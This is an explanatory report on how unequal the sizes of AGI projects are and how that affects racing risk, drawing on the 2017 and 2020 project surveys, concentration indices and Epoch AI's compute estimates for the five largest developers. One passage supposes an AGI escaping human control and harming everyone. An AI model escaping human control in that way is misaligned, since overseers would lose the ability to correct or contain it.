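# The sizes of AGI research projects and their effect on racing

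## What an AGI project is, and how unequal sizes are measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. A handful of large companies are trying to build it, along with many smaller firms, university groups and nonprofits, and these projects differ enormously in money, staff and computing power. Researchers who study the risk of an AI catastrophe have long worried about competition between projects, because one that wants to finish first may save time by skimping on safety. It is much less clear how inequality between projects affects this risk. For example, a race between ten projects of similar strength may or may not be as safe as a race between two giants and eight small groups with little chance of winning.

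If danger depended only on the number of projects, it would be the same in both cases. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models the race mathematically, found that extra teams increase the danger in most situations. But the model assumes that abilities are spread evenly between zero and a ceiling, which does not fit a field of two giants and eight small groups.

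### AGI and the projects that pursue it

Researchers disagree about how capable a machine must be to count as AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, required only that it reason across a wide range of domains. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, fails this test because it could do almost nothing else, but a fairly unsophisticated system could in principle pass. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measured this with ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and a total score of 100% means AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and most others, arguing that human thinking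 is not general in any meaningful way. Two projects that define AGI differently could each believe they had reached it first.

An AGI project is an organisation, or a unit within one, that is trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it had published some evidence of activity in the previous three years and either described its goal as AGI or worked towards something that people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They left out groups working only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless the group explicitly aimed at AGI. This rule keeps the count manageable but makes it depend on what organisations choose to announce.

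### Why being first might be worth so much

A race here means a competition in which being first is worth so much that projects may give up safety for speed. Part of the reward for being first is commercial. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to a winner-take-all contest, in which whoever reaches the key capabilities first gets a disproportionate share of the rewards. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute.

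Theorists call the larger prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge in technology and other resources to dominate the world. It is doubtful whether any project could get one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported often hearing that it is very unrealistic to imagine a single project leaping past everyone. He thought a project could win such an advantage even if AI improved gradually, though he based his case on analogies with history. However, the prize need not be real to help explain a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the mere worry that a rival could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage might push otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

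*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of catastrophe may not discourage racing. An AGI that escapes human control would harm the winner and the losers alike, so coming second protects nobody. A project that compares launching first with a rival launching first finds the same risk of catastrophe in both cases, so only the prize affects its choice. This reasoning assumes that the danger is about the same whoever wins. A project that could lower the total danger by waiting would still have a reason to wait.

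Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a developer is safe only while its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, stays above the level it has reached. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and argues that the free world should win the race, but it also counts every month of lead as valuable for safety. On either view, a close race is worse than one with room to slow down.

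### Size and capability

A project's size is the amount of computing power (or "compute"), money and staff it uses. Its capability is what it can achieve. Observers judge capability by the project's models, while theorists such as Armstrong and colleagues represent it as a single number. The most capable project is the leader, and every project behind it is a follower. The lead is the gap in capability between the leader and the second most capable project.

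Fitzgerald and colleagues cared more about capability but could only estimate size, because public documents seldom show a project's talent, management or the soundness of its technical approach. They warned that size "may be an imperfect or even misleading proxy". They sorted projects into five size classes, from about five or fewer full-time staff up to about fifty or more, and adjusted for other signs such as funding, publications and "AGI accomplishments". The adjustment means that their measure of size partly reflects capability, and the open-ended top class groups a laboratory of sixty people with one of several thousand. By this measure, the four largest projects of 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-simulation efforts, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Of these, only OpenAI and DeepMind are among the five frontier developers whose compute the research group Epoch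 AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Compute is the easiest measure of size to compare, because Epoch AI converts different chips into one unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Amazon's Trainium2, for example, equals about two-thirds of an H100. But not all of a project's compute goes into making better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to run models for its users.

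Nor do the inputs add up simply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observed that researchers without compute cannot test their ideas, and that compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He used a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under that formula, a project with ten times a rival's research compute and the same labour progresses about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are a modelling choice, but any formula of this kind will turn an advantage in a single input into a proportionally smaller advantage in speed.

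*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a project's size affects its capability. It estimates how far training compute, release date and developer explain the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, but only 32% across all 809 models. The most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of a unit of compute as small developers did, and even within one company some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. So a small project is unlikely to have the best model, but below the frontier a project's size is a poor guide to how its models rank in capability.

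In the same regression, a large gap in training compute can correspond to a much smaller gap in scores. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that answers half the questions correctly would answer about 69% of them with ten times the compute.

It is hard to tell whether that lead is big or small. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Five points near the top of an index may be a larger or smaller improvement than five points lower down. Measures taken earlier in a model's development, such as pretraining loss, have a different weakness. Pretraining loss gauges how well a raw model compresses text, and Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend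 on the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two projects could therefore have the same loss but very different capabilities. Because of these problems, analysts also state a lead as the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. Months are easier to interpret than points, though a one-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

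### Laboratory, parent company or country

A comparison of projects can also go wrong by drawing a project's boundaries in the wrong place. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Google uses some of the rest for its other businesses and rents some out, including to Anthropic. An analyst who treats the parent company as the project therefore triples DeepMind's size and credits it with chips that a direct competitor is using. Counting by ownership would also assign almost no compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs.

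Counting only the laboratory as the project is better but still imprecise. Epoch AI could not fully separate DeepMind's frontier work from its support for Google's core business. It also had to decide whether to attribute the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to those developers, a choice that changes the estimates by around 10–25%. A list can also err by splitting one project into several. Fitzgerald and colleagues, for example, listed OpenCog and SingularityNET separately, though Ben Goertzel led both.

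Countries are the coarsest unit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counts two competitors, presumably the United States and China, which leaves out competition between American companies. A project's country can also be unclear. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* list Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, although the parent company is American. A country is a sensible unit if its government can direct the laboratories or pool their resources. Otherwise the laboratory is the more natural unit, because that is where people choose between speed and safety.

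### Three shapes of inequality

Models of the race usually treat each project's strength as a random draw, and the shape of the distribution determines how far ahead the winner tends to be. For example, five projects with an average strength of 60, in arbitrary units, could have a small or large expected lead depending on the distribution.

In a uniform distribution, every value between zero and a ceiling is equally likely. With a ceiling of 120, the five projects average 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, from weakest to strongest. The gaps are equal, and the strongest project leads the next by 20 on average.

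In an exponential distribution, small values are common, and each fixed increase in strength reduces the number of projects above that level by the same proportion. Here, half of the projects that exceed any given strength exceed it by at least 42 units. The five averages are 12, 27, 47, 77 and 137, so the top two differ by 60.

A heavy-tailed distribution thins out far more slowly than an exponential one. In the example here, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.25, about two in five of the projects above any given strength are also above twice that strength. The projects' average strengths, from weakest to strongest, are 14, 18, 24, 41 and 203, so the strongest averages about five times the strength of its nearest rival. In both distributions most projects are small and a few are very large, but only the heavy-tailed one routinely produces a single project far larger than all the others.

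The effect of new entrants also depends on how project sizes are distributed. Going from five projects to ten cuts the average gap between the two largest from 20 to 11 in the uniform case, because sizes have a fixed maximum and more projects fall close to it. In the exponential case the gap stays at 60. In the heavy-tailed case it grows from about 162 to about 280, because each new project could be far larger than the rest. We therefore can't tell whether the contest has become closer just from knowing that the number of projects has doubled.

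It is hard to tell from real data which shape is right, because five frontier developers are too few to distinguish an exponential distribution from a heavy-tailed one. Size and capability may also follow different distributions.

### Number, concentration and lead

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, is a standard economic measure of inequality between competitors. The US Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. It ranges from near 0, for many small firms of equal size, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight. For AGI projects, the shares can be of compute, money or staff.

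If five projects have 20% each, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If the shares are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, it is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150. If the shares are 44, 44, 4, 4 and 4, it is 1,936 + 1,936 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 3,920. The table also includes the two ten-project fields from the opening question, with each giant at 40% and each small group at 2.5%.

| Shares of the total (%) | Number of projects | Concentration index | Gap between first and second (percentage points) |
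|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two of 40, eight of 2.5 | 10 | 3,250 | 0 |
| Five of 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 5 | 4,150 | 40 |
| 44, 44, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 3,920 | 0 |

US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. They chose that threshold for judging mergers, and it is of little use for understanding races. Five projects of equal size would exceed it, with an index of 2,000.

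The index also does not capture the size of the leader's margin over its nearest rival, which matters a great deal in a race. The 60-20-10-5-5 field and the 44-44-4-4-4 field are about equally concentrated, yet the first has a clear leader and the second has a tie at the top. If danger comes from a rival close behind, the second field should be much more dangerous. The number of projects, the concentration of resources and the lead are separate quantities, and a claim about one cannot be assumed to hold for the others. The last column of the table shows a gap in size, which is a lead only to the extent that size turns into capability.

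A merger reduces the number of projects and raises the index, but it can either narrow or widen the gap between the two largest projects. For example, if five projects have shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, and the projects with 20 and 10 percent merge, four projects remain, the index rises to 4,550, and the gap narrows from 40 points to 30. If the project with 60 percent absorbs the one with 20 percent instead, four projects also remain, but the index rises to 6,550 and the gap widens to 70 points.

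## Counts of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects in 30 countries. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, found 72 projects in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching rather than growth in the field.

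### How the surveys found and sorted projects

Both surveys relied on what projects had made public. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Baum compiled the first from 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and keyword searches. For the second, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a company database; GitHub, a code-sharing site; and suggestions from readers. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 26 came from these additions. Without them, the 2020 count would have been 46, one more than in 2017.

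The team also recounted the 2017 projects using the wider search and found that at least 70 were active that year. By 2020, 13 of these had dropped out and 15 new ones had appeared, so the number actually rose from about 70 to 72.

The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had any visible update in the three-year window, even one that showed no technical progress. It therefore included Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just closed, and Astrum, a start-up that may have had no full-time employees after its founder took a job elsewhere. It excluded 39 other projects that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Its authors suspected that some of these used the term to attract attention.

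The 2020 survey judged the size of projects that did not list their staff by looking for employees on LinkedIn. It tried to count only the part of each organisation devoted to AGI, and it put Microsoft Research AI one class below the top although it had more than 100 researchers. Baum had used no fixed staff ranges in 2017, so some projects changed class without changing size. Blue Brain, a Swiss brain-simulation project, moved up to "large" for this reason.

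### Many small projects and a few large ones

The table gives the size classes for both years under the 2020 ranges. Its last column tallies the survey's individual project entries.

| Size class | Approximate full-time staff | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 | Active on safety in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 | 4 |
| Small-medium | 5–15 | 12 | 21 | 23 | 7 |
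| Medium | 15–30 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Medium-large | 30–50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 45 | 70 | 72 | 18 |

The number of AGI projects rose by 60%, from 45 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, but the top of the field did not change. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 37 were in the two smallest size classes and none were in the two largest. If the danger of a race comes from the few strongest projects, this increase hardly matters.

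According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the largest projects had teams of more than 100, over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. The ratio is this high in large part because some projects were hobbies that took up less than one person's working time.

These data were collected partly to check the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that abilities are spread evenly. If staff numbers had been spread evenly from zero to 100, about half of the 72 projects would have had more than 50 people, but only four did. An exponential distribution also fits badly, because one that matches the 19 projects with more than about 15 staff would put fewer than one project above 50.

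A heavy-tailed distribution fits the counts better. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, doubling the threshold halves the number of projects above it. Scaled to the 42 projects with more than about five staff, this distribution predicts 14 projects above 15 staff, 7 above 30 and 4 above 50. The survey found 19, 6 and 4. This is weak evidence, because the size classes are approximate and only six projects have more than 30 staff.

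### What became of the four largest

Two of the four large projects of 2020, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and OpenAI, went on to lead the field. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, have closed.

The Human Brain Project set out to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. It ended in 2023 after ten years, with around 500 scientists and some €600 million spent, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts. It was hardly a failure on its own terms. An expert panel reviewed it for the European Commission and reached a strongly positive verdict, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, but the panel was praising its contribution to brain research. (EBRAINS is a research infrastructure that the project left behind.)

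The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 and employed more than 350 people over that time, according to its *Press Resources*. Its final goals, set out in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, were a model of the whole mouse brain and an open platform of data and software for neuroscientists. Fitzgerald and colleagues included such work because they classed brain emulation, which means running a biological brain on a computer, as a type of AGI. They also recorded that Blue Brain was simulating a mouse.

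Headcount in 2020 has a mixed record as a predictor of which projects would lead. Two of the four largest projects are among the five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks, and none of the 53 projects in the two smallest size classes is. Even this modest success is not due to headcount alone, because the size classes partly reflect capability.

Funding would not have distinguished the projects that succeeded from those that didn't either. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the Human Brain Project began with a commitment of about $1 billion. Their outcomes differed because of what they were trying to build and how, which measures of size leave out. A ranking from 2020 also could not have included Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, so a list can miss a project that becomes a leader within a few years.

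### Racing and cooperation

Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large number of projects is cause for concern. Fitzgerald and colleagues nevertheless thought that a risky race might be avoidable, largely because the projects were less separate than the model assumes. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research. Henry Markram had started both Swiss brain projects. Marcus Hutter, who led an Australian project called AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind. Of the nine projects with a Chinese leader or partner, six also involved the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw these links as signs of a community working partly towards common goals.

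Thirty-eight projects said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity as a whole. The paper describes this as encouraging, because projects that agree on goals may care less about beating one another. It also found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

The argument from goals is the weaker one. Companies ran or helped to run 45 of the projects, yet only three projects named profit as an aim. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that some projects might present an ethical front while recklessly pursuing their own interests. Even two projects that sincerely want to benefit humanity may race if each believes it would be dangerous to let the other go first.

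The links between projects are better evidence because they are documented. But they show only that people at different projects could talk to each other. A survey of websites and publications could not establish whether a leading project would slow down for a follower, or whether a follower would stop trying to catch up. The links were also sparser among the newly found projects, many of them small private companies.

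Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that the great differences in size may favour focusing policy on larger projects. Geography also supports this focus, since the six projects in the top two classes had their headquarters in just three countries (the United States, Britain and Switzerland), while the full list had project leaders in 23. Baum had observed in 2017 that all of the larger projects were in the United States or an allied country, although Switzerland is not a formal US ally.

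A policy of watching the largest projects could still miss work done elsewhere. Thirty-three projects had put at least some of their code online, where anyone could build on it, and the authors acknowledged that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and succeed first. Since 2020 the leaders have come from large projects or from newcomers, which is a good reason to watch the largest projects as long as someone keeps looking for new ones.

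### Size and engagement on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues called a project active on safety if it had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety. Eighteen projects met that standard. Twelve more acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. The researchers could not identify a position for the other 38.

Larger projects were more often active on safety. The share was 13% among small projects, 30% among small-medium ones and 31% among medium ones, and three of the six projects in the top two classes were active. These figures are weak evidence that size itself matters. The three were DeepMind, OpenAI and Vicarious, an American AI company, while both of the large projects without an identifiable position were academic. Academic projects in general paid little attention to safety, so the type of institution may explain the pattern at the top as well as size does. Large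 projects are also more likely to leave a public trace of any safety work they do.

The label also covered very different levels of effort. DeepMind received it for long-term safety research with OpenAI. Susaro, a small company, received it for promising an unprecedented degree of safety in its systems, although its head had dismissed AGI doomsday scenarios as "logically incoherent". These data give little reason to expect projects to become more careful as they grow.

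### What the count leaves out

Fitzgerald and colleagues described their count of 72 projects as a lower bound, because they searched in English and could find only what projects had published. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, and they guessed that about as many were hidden in 2020. They would also have missed a secret military programme. Searching only in English matters most for China. Baum had found six projects there in 2017, all small, though some belonged to organisations that could expand them quickly. The 2020 survey found five, none larger than medium-sized.

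The rule excluding groups that worked only on deep learning caused the most serious omission. The authors searched seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI project at any of them. They excluded Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, because they considered it focused on narrow AI. They acknowledged that the landscape would look "substantially different" if AGI could come from deep learning. Today's frontier systems are deep learning systems, so the rule excluded much of the field from which the present leaders drew their methods.

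The surveys also did not measure compute. Leaving it out was easier to defend in 2020, when it was more plausible that AGI might be developed anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources", according to the 2020 survey.

Finally, a count gives every project the same weight. Drayker, a Brazilian project with one visible team member, adds as much to the total as DeepMind does. Weighting by staff would help, but the top size class has no upper limit, so the weights of the four large projects are uncertain. If each of the four had 100 staff and every other project were at the middle of its size range, the four would employ 37% of all staff and the concentration index would be about 450. With 500 staff each, they would employ 75% and the index would be about 1,400. Both cases are consistent with the published size classes and the count of 72 projects.

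The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute still featured the 2020 survey, with its 72 projects, on its *Artificial Intelligence* page in January 2025, but the count is now badly out of date. About a fifth of the projects active in 2017 were inactive by 2020. If projects continued to go inactive at that rate, roughly a third of the 72 would be inactive by 2026, and an unknown number of new ones would have started. Epoch AI's newer estimates track the compute of a few developers and do not try to list the whole field.

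## Compute, money and staff at the largest developers

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects of 2020 mainly by staff. Compute is the best-documented input for today's leaders. Epoch AI (2026) believes five developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). It started with these five partly because it knows the American industry best, so its data don't show which developer ranks sixth.

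### From gigawatts to chips

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from electricity, spending and data centres. It sets a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. A program then draws one value at random from every range, calculates the resulting compute, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. Some of the ranges are guesses, so the interval reflects Epoch AI's judgement as well as its data.

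OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. It allows for rounding, and for a one-in-ten chance that the figures include cooling and other building overheads. An H100 draws about 1,275 watts of server power, and a GB200, a newer chip that equals about 2.5 H100s, draws about 1,833. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

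The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. Because OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, Epoch AI used a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI also assumed that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Its central estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

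Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. If its compute were in the same proportion, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval. But this comparison could understate Anthropic's compute, because its fleet may have grown mostly late in the year and Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less than Nvidia's. Two Amazon campuses linked to Anthropic also held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips, and Anthropic was renting Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, which supports the higher figure.

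For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the calculation runs downwards from the parent company. Epoch AI reckons that 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were up and running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall:

5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million.

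Epoch AI similarly estimates that Meta's laboratory gets 52% of the company's compute. Meta uses most of the rest to choose which posts and adverts people see. Neither Google nor Meta publishes these shares, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate for DeepMind involves "significant guesswork". SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, because nearly all of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed much of what they contain.

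### The five largest developers

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents. The figure for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 is slightly higher than the 615,000 in Epoch AI's September announcement because Epoch AI has since changed its model.

| Developer | Where its compute comes from | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of the five, 2025 |
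|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | Allocated by Google | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Rented | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly allocated by Meta | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly owned by SpaceX | 203 | 635 | 587–787 | 10% |

OpenAI had an estimated 1.10 times as much compute as DeepMind, but either could have been ahead. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval and OpenAI at the bottom of its own, DeepMind would have twice as much compute, and the reverse case would give OpenAI a similar lead. A year earlier, the central estimates put DeepMind about 9% ahead.

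The concentration index among the five developers is about 2,210, only slightly above the 2,000 that five equal developers would score. Uncertainty about individual developers hardly affects this result. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others at their central estimates, the index would be about 2,440. The index was about 2,200 at the end of 2024, so it changed little in 2025, although the five developers' combined compute roughly quadrupled.

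Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The article estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two, which puts OpenAI's share between 10% and 15%. The later estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller. The 51% figure is probably too high, because slower installation would also leave DeepMind and Meta with fewer working chips.

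These totals include the compute that developers use to serve customers, which contributes to AGI only indirectly. The order at the top may be different for research and training alone. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used about a million, though it calls this weak evidence. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so its research compute was closer to OpenAI's than the table suggests.

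### Owners, renters and landlords

Ownership of compute is also highly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of these five companies, only Google and Meta also have a laboratory among the five largest users of compute.

A developer can grow quickly by renting compute, even from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The largest Amazon campus it uses grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. These two additions alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.67 million H100-equivalents, nearly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

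SpaceX was expanding at the same time. By mid-2026 its two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these remained for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, after the deal with Anthropic. SpaceXAI therefore had more compute than before, even though SpaceX had rented a large amount to a competitor. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October 2026.

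These arrangements make a project's size harder to define. A developer that depends on a competitor's chips may lose them when the contract ends, whereas chips it owns are harder to take away. But SpaceX now earns money from a rival at a rate of $15 billion a year, which gives it a financial reason to want that rival to keep going.

### Spending in 2026

Nobody has published estimates of all five developers' compute for late 2026, but spending suggests that the leading developers have become even closer in compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

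OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of that average, whereas its spending for the whole of 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's spending probably rose during the year, so its third quarter may have been well above its average, in which case the 80% figure somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative spending. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI also put the two companies close together in power capacity, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

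Spending is an unreliable guide to compute, however, because developers pay very different prices. Anthropic's rent for its part of Colossus is close to what OpenAI paid for all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the rent includes a large premium. DeepMind, by contrast, uses Google's own chips and pays no cloud company a profit margin, so a unit of compute probably costs it less than half of what OpenAI pays.

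The two fastest-growing developers could also end up with most of the world's compute. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of it. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This isn't a forecast, and the growth would require enormous investment, since spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. But it shows that the field could become much more concentrated while the leader stayed only slightly ahead of its nearest rival.

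### Staff

Staff are harder to compare than compute. The 2020 survey could sort projects by headcount because most were small and did little besides research, while today's leading developers also employ people to sell and support products. Spending gives a rough idea of research staffing. OpenAI had about $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, including about $8 billion for compute, which leaves about $11 billion for researchers, data and everything else.

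Anthropic spent far less than OpenAI. Its projections for 2025, which Epoch AI used in a breakdown of company spending, showed $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Compute accounted for $6.8 billion of that, leaving about $3 billion for staff and everything else. The comparison is loose because the two companies' figures cover different things and may treat pay in shares differently, but it suggests that Anthropic was further behind OpenAI in what it could pay people than in compute.

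Headcount also does not show how much developers will pay for particular people. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, and Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Some compute now does work that staff used to do. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Two laboratories with the same number of researchers could therefore have very different amounts of research labour.

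### Below the top five

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Meta's laboratory used. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but it doubts that the total reaches the millions needed to close the gap.

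Individual Chinese developers are smaller still. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced compute. One percent of the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of SpaceXAI's compute.

The gap in money is similar. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The four US companies' average planned spending for the year is about nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

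New American start-ups are also far behind the five. Reflection AI, which develops models, agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. If it pays the same rate as Google, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

The most important unknowns are Amazon and Microsoft. Both own enormous amounts of compute and develop their own models, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how much compute those efforts use. Either company could be a sixth developer on the scale of the five largest. The rest of the world's compute is largely used for other things, such as recommending content, generating images and running freely available models, so a new competitor couldn't simply take it over.

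### The United States and China

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in compute at 9 to 1, while Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly 7 to 1. The gap in ownership is larger, with the five biggest American owners alone holding about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. The ownership figures omit smuggled chips and overseas rentals, which may account for part of the difference.

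The five American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their advantage over Chinese developers would be about 6 to 1 even if every Chinese-owned chip served a frontier laboratory, and about 12 to 1 if only half did, as is roughly the case at Google and Meta.

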